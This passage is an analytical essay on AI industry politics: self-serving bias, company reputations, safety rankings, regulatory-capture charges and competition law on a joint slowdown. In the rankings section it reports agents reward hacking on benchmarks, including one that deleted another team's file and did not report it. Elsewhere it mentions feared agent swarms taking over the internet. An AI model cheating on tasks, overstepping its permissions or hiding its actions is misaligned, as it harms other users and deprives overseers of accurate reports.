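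The motorcyclists' guesses were about $14,500 higher than the drivers', and the settlements they considered fair were about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle. In a second experiment, some pairs learned which side each student was on only after reading the evidence. Of these pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew from the start. In a third, 4% of pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own cases failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who did not.

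Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found a similar bias in *Self-Persuasion* (2022), which studied experienced debaters at international competitions that assign sides at random. The debaters came to believe facts that favoured whichever side they had drawn. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted after an hour of argument and despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy.

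The dispute over how to measure AI progress could easily involve the same bias. OpenAI and Anthropic may each sincerely believe that the measure that favors it is fairer. They can't copy the students who read the evidence before learning their role, because each company already knows its own scores. They can still list the weaknesses in their own proposals, as Pachocki did in acknowledging that a limit on perplexity would miss advances made outside pretraining.

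Who gets credit for a proposal also affects how people judge it. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in California about a plan for deep American and Soviet cuts in nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan was Ronald Reagan's, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44% of those told it was Mikhail Gorbachev's. Some of that suspicion was reasonable, because an adversary's offer is more likely to contain a catch.

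The September endorsements are a counterexample, since Amodei's rivals backed him by name. Musk was among them, although Berkowitz notes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. But praising the direction of a rival's essay doesn't commit anyone to its details, and by the end of November OpenAI was promoting its own scheme. The schemes do differ, so vanity may not be the reason, but a company gets more credit for a plan it wrote.

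### Reputations at stake on both sides

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Musk signed the letter, then contradicted it by building such models at his own AI company, which he announced that July. Altman said in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance". Because he had objected to its details, he could support a slower pace three years later without contradicting himself much.

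Some investors have made it harder for themselves to change position. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) said that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". An investor who had only called a pause impractical could accept a 60-day wait as a reasonable compromise, but Andreessen would have to explain why he now accepted a delay after likening it to murder.

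Sceptics who dismissed AI as overhyped have a poor record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. They had an obvious interest in promising fast progress, but anyone who had rejected warnings about AI as sales talk would now have to admit that their promises were roughly right.

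Safety advocates have the opposite problem if they name a date that turns out too early. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a race to superintelligence that could end in catastrophe. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes quietly, opponents will probably use the title to discredit the case for limits, although that case does not depend on one year.

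Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, nevertheless published a score that counted against them, which forecasters who cared mainly about their reputations would not have done. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

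Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November debate that Patel hosted on his podcast, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Even so, they agreed that society needed a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if safety might require a global treaty. Neither had to give up his forecast to agree on this, so an agreement should be easier to join if it doesn't require people to admit that their past predictions were wrong.

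### What changed people's minds in 2026

Amodei said he changed his own position because the world had changed. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are, in his view, worth studying, and the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that the time was needed. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

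This explanation lets Amodei support a slowdown without conceding that he was wrong to oppose one. It is partly convincing, since the models of 2023 were poor subjects for research on autonomous agents. But he also says a slower pace would give the public more time to decide how society should use AI. Voters and legislators could have used extra time in 2023 too, even though the models were weak. He has not reversed himself completely, because he still opposes a pause.

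The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a larger change. He once said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. He writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he had spent a year and a half as one of the main people arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities and were less useful at work as a result. On 13 November he announced that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

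Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research consists largely of similar problems, in which a model can try many ideas and test which ones work. He also cites the evaluator METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and reported that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

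Patel had also been debating the question for months, on and off the podcast. He could change his position without abandoning his old argument. He still thinks models lack important learning abilities, but he now believes they can transform AI research anyway. A podcaster also risks less than a chief executive by changing his mind, and a striking reversal may attract listeners.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the professional forecasters at Sentinel had also brought their date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, again because AI had begun to speed up AI research. Todd also admitted that his March 2025 forecasts had been too slow, although critics had accused him at the time of believing executives' hype.

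These people changed their minds in response to results that others could check, and most of them revised a forecast, which is easier than giving up a business strategy. The best-known opponents of a slowdown have not made a similar change. In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown would look self-serving. A company that fully slowed down in response would gain some credibility and make Sacks's position harder to defend.

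### The race to the top

Concern for reputation can also encourage restraint. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be seen as responsible. He describes three ways it can work: companies can adopt safety techniques that others publish, rivals copy responsible practices to compete for the talented staff they attract, and detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

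Amodei's main evidence is the messages that recruits send, at his request, to the companies they turned down. He says that these work "almost without fail", but this is a proponent's own testimony, and he names neither the companies nor the practices. The claim is still plausible, because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and other developers published safety policies soon after Anthropic published its first.

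The mechanism works best for measures that recruits and customers can see and that require little sacrifice from a company, and is much weaker when restraint means losing the lead. In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, tells Krishan (2026) that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and would lose to competitors if they stopped abruptly. Tegmark concludes that only binding standards for everyone can work. Amodei now wants binding rules too, so he and Tegmark disagree less about whether reputation is enough than about how much it has achieved so far.

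### Public safety rankings

Recruits, customers and journalists can compare companies more easily by looking at a ranking than by reading their policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

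The table compares these scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for the seven companies in both editions. An A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
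| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

The institute campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement on the subject, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). However, these are two of 37 indicators, and outside experts decide the grades. Money may also affect the results, since a rich company can afford more testing and reports. Tegmark would not say whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and most experienced.

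Other rankings test the models themselves. On 1 December the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

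The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. SpaceXAI does badly in both rankings, but Google is third of nine in the index and made the worst model in Gray Swan's test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a third ranking, published the same day, of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company can advertise whichever ranking makes it look best.

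### Whether rankings change what companies do

Six of the seven companies in the table improved, but the average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47, and the indicators changed between editions. Several developers published fuller safety policies, which the institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The law may therefore explain improvements that look like responses to the ranking.

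Anthropic's score rose slightly in a period when the company withdrew its promise to pause alone. The reviewers criticised the retreat and recommended that Anthropic reverse it, but the company kept first place because it still did better than its rivals in most other areas. A ranking of companies against one another puts little pressure on the leader if the others are retreating too.

There is better evidence that rankings affect what companies disclose. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led from Stanford University, scores major developers on openness, and the average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, its researchers asked companies to submit information directly, and some disclosed things they had not published before. The average fell to about 40 in 2025, under revised criteria, so the earlier gain may not have lasted.

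Ratings have changed companies' conduct in other industries. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found that companies with poor environmental ratings later cut their pollution more than other companies did. The ratings had the most effect on companies that could improve cheaply or faced strict regulation. If AI developers respond similarly, a bad score might persuade a developer to fix a model that cheats, since cheating also annoys customers, but would be less likely to persuade it to delay a launch.

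Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is too new to have affected developers' behavior. It gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a cheating rate of 8.0%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but Google released Neon in November, before the tracker existed. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models to pass. If the worst performers improve on those questions over the next year, and faster than on problems that nobody ranks, that would be good evidence that a public score had changed developers' behavior.

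## Critics, their own stakes and the charge of regulatory capture

People who judge AI companies have interests too. The Future of Life Institute grades developers while campaigning against what they are trying to build, and Gray Swan sells security to the kind of company it ranks. Investors and officials who accuse leading developers of regulatory capture, meaning seeking safety rules to shut out competitors, also have money or influence at stake. The accusation matters even if it is false, because a legislator who believes it may vote against a limit on AI without asking whether the limit would work.

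### Where the charge comes from

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then uses it to keep newcomers out. One of his examples was trucking in the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. The need to protect roads would not explain why the limit depended on the number of stations.

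Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules often have moral support as well. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support those politicians, without either group having to lie or speak to the other.

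Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source competitors. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

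### The case against Anthropic

The strongest version of the charge could be true even if everyone at Anthropic is honest. The company already tests its models, publishes risk reports and employs people to deal with regulators. A law requiring all this would cost it little, but a newcomer would have to start from scratch. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but sees in his September essay "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and thinks the company would revise them if they got in its way.

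Sacks is less charitable. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). The following March he said that the company wanted developers to need Washington's permission to release a model, although he allowed that its motive might be ideological (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). By August he was calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicting that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on (Kahn, 2026).

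Several investors share his view. In *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, Mollman (2023) describes a talk in which Gurley credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. In 2026 Gurley called Anthropic "one of the most aggressive lobbying startups of all time", according to Benzinga's *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software*. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, took a similar position in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which asks the government to favour start-ups over established companies.

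Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, distrusts the companies for another reason. In *The real AI fight* (2023), he argued that the two sides quarrelling over superintelligence, those who fear it and those who want to hurry it, both overrate AI. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics call this "doom marketing". The models' progress since 2023 has undermined the idea that the warnings were hype for a weak product, but a company can also profit from a true warning.

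Critics got firmer evidence in October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas written as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, including ideas about pacing that the company did not yet know how to turn into law.

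Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that when a company circulates a bill, that bill becomes the starting point for bargaining. In the draft, Anthropic, a leading developer, tried to write the law that would govern it and to remove some laws that already do. That would be a kind of capture, but it would also have relieved Anthropic's large rivals of those laws. It would have done little to shut out start-ups, which the main state laws largely exempt.

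### What the rules would do to newcomers

One way to test the charge, as in Stigler's trucking example, is to check whom the rules exempt. The main duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds exempt small start-ups. Anthropic is far above the revenue threshold, having taken in $500 million about every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

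Anthropic's leaders point to such exemptions when they answer the charge. Jack Clark argues, according to The Decoder, that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". According to Kahn, Amodei said in August that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. The text of SB 53 supports him. However, a challenger that grew quickly would soon cross a fixed threshold and have to start complying just as it became a serious competitor.

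The charge is more plausible when it concerns open-weight models. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in blind tests of one kind of coding and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Google and OpenAI also depend on selling access to closed models, but unlike Anthropic they signed that month's letter defending open models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out.

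Amodei responded that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called the harmless ones a public good. But he wants mandatory safety tests for all capable systems, open or closed, according to Quartz (2026). If the tests covered misuse, open models would have a harder time passing, since anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. That would protect Anthropic from cheap competition. But removable safeguards are also the main reason to worry about powerful open models, so one cannot tell from the rule alone why Anthropic supports it.

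Kahn compares AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must obey rules on food safety and labour. Large chains probably comply more easily, but the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is limited because starting a frontier AI company costs far more than opening a restaurant. But that difference also weakens the capture argument, because a newcomer that has to spend billions of dollars on computing will not usually fail because of the cost of a safety test.

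Other replies concern motive. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Hoffman had backed OpenAI early and sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so he had some reason to prefer that Anthropic struggle. Olson quotes Gavin Baker, the investor who thinks Amodei is sincere and would also profit, as objecting that he does not want "a few humans in control of intelligence", a fear that would be reasonable even if those few people meant well.

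*VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026) reports that regulatory capture frightens Gurley less than what he calls the Dr Frankenstein theory, that Anthropic's leaders truly believe they are creating a kind of god. If he is right, Anthropic's pleas for regulation are sincere rather than a commercial trick. Evidence for the Dr Frankenstein theory therefore tends to weaken the charge of regulatory capture, and vice versa.

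Karpf also claims that Amodei thinks the public should trust the industry to regulate itself. But Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves, Fortune (2026) reported, and he has since outlined a federal law. Karpf's better argument is that an industry should not design its own regulator, even if its leaders mean well. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

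### Investors and executives who oppose limits

People who allege regulatory capture often have money in companies that new rules might affect. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held while in government, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He had ethics waivers, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest.

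Andreessen and Horowitz's firm led a large investment in 2023 in Mistral, a French developer known for open-weight models. The firm also owns shares in OpenAI, so it would gain something from a rule that protected the leading developers. Benchmark, where Gurley became known, has backed Fireworks AI, which sells access to open models. Gurley had stepped back from Benchmark's newer funds by then, so he may have little to gain from that investment. Jensen Huang's interest is simpler, since his company, Nvidia, sells more chips when developers race.

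These investments don't make the capture argument wrong, any more than Anthropic's shares make its warnings wrong. An investor may also have bought into open-weight companies because he already believed open models were better for society. But if Andreessen counts people who receive money to spread alarm as bootleggers, he should also count people who receive money when a law fails, including himself.

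Elon Musk has been both a critic of AI development and a developer. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the open letter he signed calling for a six-month pause. xAI had no models yet, so the pause would have held back its future competitors while it hired staff and bought chips. But Musk had also warned about AI for years and given money to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter. His signature is consistent with either self-interest or concern about AI, but his later support for SB 1047, which could have constrained xAI, is better evidence that he was worried.

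### Campaigners, authors and safety organisations

Warning about AI can also bring in money. Campaign groups raise funds from people who fear AI, and authors sell books about it. Nate Soares, for example, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades. Among sceptics, Doctorow and the psychologist Gary Marcus have both written books criticising the AI industry. These sums are tiny compared with a venture capitalist's, but a writer known for one view of AI would lose readers and standing by abandoning it.

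Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, once had a more direct conflict of interest. His centre's political arm sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors. At the same time, he owned part of Gray Swan, a company he had helped to found. When critics pointed this out in July 2024, he gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Giving up the stake removed one reason to doubt his judgement of the bill.

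Safety organisations also have close ties to the companies they study. Olson reports that many employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of models for their research, and take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Some of those funders have made money from Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the field, also invested early. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, so groups that criticise the company may offend future donors.

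These ties could make safety groups too gentle with Anthropic, although other critics accuse the groups of exaggerating danger to help the company. The problem is worse because few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at a developer or with a developer's help. Olson adds that some well-connected figures in Washington are considering starting evaluation firms. Their firms would have fewer ties to Anthropic but would profit from rules that made evaluation compulsory.

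### METR's independence from Anthropic

The dispute about independence is sharpest over METR, a nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR has said it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing. Olson reports that industry sceptics regard METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as a "non-starter" for competitors.

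Karpf asks who would pay evaluators based inside Anthropic, where he has seen junior jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic's investors funded similar salaries for the evaluators, he argues, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply to work at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

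METR's publications are evidence against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted in October that METR had questioned the methods behind one of the company's risk reports. In November, after reviewing Anthropic's August report, METR concluded that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

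This is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but METR needs a reputation for independence, so some criticism serves its interests. The finding that Anthropic was improving twice as fast as before may also have pleased investors who were about to buy its shares. A finding that stopped Anthropic from going ahead with a launch would be a harder test of METR's independence. The redactions support Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic still controls much of what the public can learn from METR's judgement, even if METR judges freely.

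### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and they accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signers by the following evening, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 by 24 November.

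Hendrycks told the press that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The coalition members' interests differed as much as their opinions. The founders of PauseAI, which wants to stop frontier development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it.

| Signer | Position | Possible interest in weakening Anthropic |
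|---|---|---|
| Thomas Wolf | Co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models | More business if open models stay unrestricted |
| George Hotz | Founder of the tiny corp, which sells computers for running AI | More demand if customers can run models themselves |
| Igor Babuschkin | Head of River AI and co-founder of xAI | Competition for staff, and any xAI shares he has kept |
| Mary Rasenberger | Head of the Authors Guild | Represents writers in disputes with AI companies over their books |
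| Nate Soares | President of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Support for a campaign to stop superintelligence |
| Peter Scholze and James Maynard | Mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal | No obvious commercial one |

Hendrycks had a tie too, as he became safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar and no shares. By contrast, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed even though Tallinn, who founded the Future of Life Institute with them, had been one of Anthropic's largest early investors. The signers' interests were so varied that no single one can explain the statement. But their agreement is also weaker than it looks, because they could all reject Anthropic without agreeing on what it should do instead.

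The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its safety pledges, but hardly "quietly", since it announced the February change and gave reasons. The Center for AI Safety's accompanying *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects to the gap between the company's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. The prospectus confirms the attempt, though Anthropic also proposes a law that would slow it. The signers say that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", while Constantin reports the centre's complaint that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. Both could be true if Anthropic wants rules strict enough to burden others but loose enough not to burden itself. The record on SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act is better evidence that it lobbied to weaken bills than that it planned to exclude newcomers.

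In a longer essay, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argued that a company that takes on building superintelligence has a duty to do all it can to change the circumstances that force it to race. He complained that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject and then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In 2023 Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

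Anthropic's leaders defended its record in general terms. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei, speaking at the Nasdaq exchange the day after the statement appeared, said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. He also compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now reach 200. He said Anthropic had chosen 90 (50% faster than before) and was using the rest of its capacity to build models "in the right way" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

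In September, an Anthropic spokesperson had answered an earlier critic by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The Future of Life Institute's graders agreed that Anthropic was safer than its rivals, but the C+ they gave it suggests that being safer than them does not make it safe. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. The split may make an agreement harder to reach, because Anthropic could once have expected that movement to vouch for its proposals.

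### How suspicion works by itself

People tend to value an offer less because an opponent made it, a habit psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the Californian experiment with Reagan's and Gorbachev's names, a third group heard that neutral analysts had written the plan for nuclear cuts, and 80% of them thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That share was 36 percentage points lower among people told the plan was Gorbachev's, and only 10 points higher among those told it was Reagan's.

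Lee Ross and his colleagues then studied a dispute at Stanford, their own university, where many students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. They described two compromises. The university could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police, or it could set a deadline for selling all the shares if apartheid continued. When students heard that the university was about to set a deadline, 85% said the immediate partial sale would be the bigger concession, compared with only 40% when they heard that it was about to make the partial sale. In 2002 Ifat Maoz and colleagues similarly reported that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower if they believed that Palestinians had written it.

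Some discount is sensible, but the Stanford students could read both plans, and they liked a plan less mainly because it was on offer. If people react to AI companies in the same way, a developer can make a limit less popular by agreeing to it. Anthropic would then be a poor sponsor for its own ideas, and each essay Amodei writes defending them would give his opponents another reason to think he gains from them. The result for neutral analysts is more hopeful because it suggests the same limit would lose little support if someone without a stake proposed it.

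### How to weigh an interested argument

Readers can check a factual claim, such as whether SB 53 exempts start-ups, without trusting Amodei or Sacks or working out what either wants. The details that affect the speaker's profits, such as thresholds, start dates and the laws a bill would override, deserve the closest scrutiny, because a sincere supporter and one who stands to profit can agree on a law's purpose but differ over these details.

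Some claims are harder to check, such as a warning that future models will be dangerous. The value of such a warning depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if it were true than if it were false:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of saying it if true ÷ chance of saying it if false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If a company would call for rules 90% of the time when the danger was real and 80% of the time when it was not, its call should raise the listener's estimate only to about 53%. A self-interested statement of this kind is weak evidence for a claim, but it is not evidence against it.

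A statement against interest can be much stronger evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. If someone in his position would admit this 30% of the time when it was true and 3% of the time when it was false, the admission should raise a reader's estimate that it is true from 50% to 91%.

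The percentages are invented, but the two cases do differ. A call for rules may make a company look good, whereas The State of AI observes that no bank selling shares would want such a headline weeks before a listing. It also notes that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, a caveat that many headlines left out. By the same standard, an investor in open models deserves some credit for admitting that such models can be dangerous, as does a campaigner for publishing a forecast that turned out too alarming.

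Actions can carry more weight than statements if they are expensive enough. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too expensive, which requires that

cost to a sincere actor ≤ benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere actor

Suppose that a careful developer would lose 10 units by opening its records to outsiders, and a careless one, which has more to hide, would lose 60. If being believed is worth 40, only the careful developer will open its records, and the public can tell the two apart. If being believed is worth 80, both will do it and the public can't tell which is careful. Signing a letter or praising a rival's essay takes so little sacrifice that almost anyone might do it. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no company calling for restraint had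 named a model that would arrive later as a result. Anthropic's delay in training its next model and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were more convincing because both companies gave up time in the race.

Critics affect the middle term of that inequality, the benefit of being believed. If they dismissed every sacrifice as marketing, that benefit might fall from 40 to 5, and even the careful developer would no longer gain by opening its records. Critics who want developers to slow down therefore have a reason to say in advance which action would change their minds, and to give credit when a company takes it.

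## Why competition law treats a joint slowdown with suspicion

AI developers might break American law by agreeing to slow down, even if they all wanted to prevent a disaster. Courts look mainly at how an agreement affects competition, and an agreement among rivals to build less has much the same effect as a cartel.

### What a slowdown has in common with a cartel

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year and spend $5 billion of it on training better models. If both halve that spending, each saves $2.5 billion, and because both products improve more slowly, neither loses customers to the other. Customers keep paying the same price for models that are worse than they would have been. The savings and the effect on customers would be the same whether the developers slowed down because they feared the technology or because they wanted more profit.

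Economists usually welcome a prisoner's dilemma among sellers, because the fear of losing customers keeps prices down and quality up. Competition law exists largely to stop companies from escaping this pressure to compete. AI is an awkward case because the same fear may make developers careless with the lives of people who aren't their customers.

Companies have colluded to hold technology back before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay devices that cut pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements allegedly made products more harmful, whereas an AI slowdown is meant to make them less harmful, but a court reviewing a new agreement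 has to work out which kind it is.

### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Breaking it can be a crime, and customers who sue successfully collect three times their losses. Section 1 applies only if at least two companies have agreed on something, so Anthropic does not break it by delaying a model on its own, even if its customers wanted the model.

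Courts judge most agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by improving the product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

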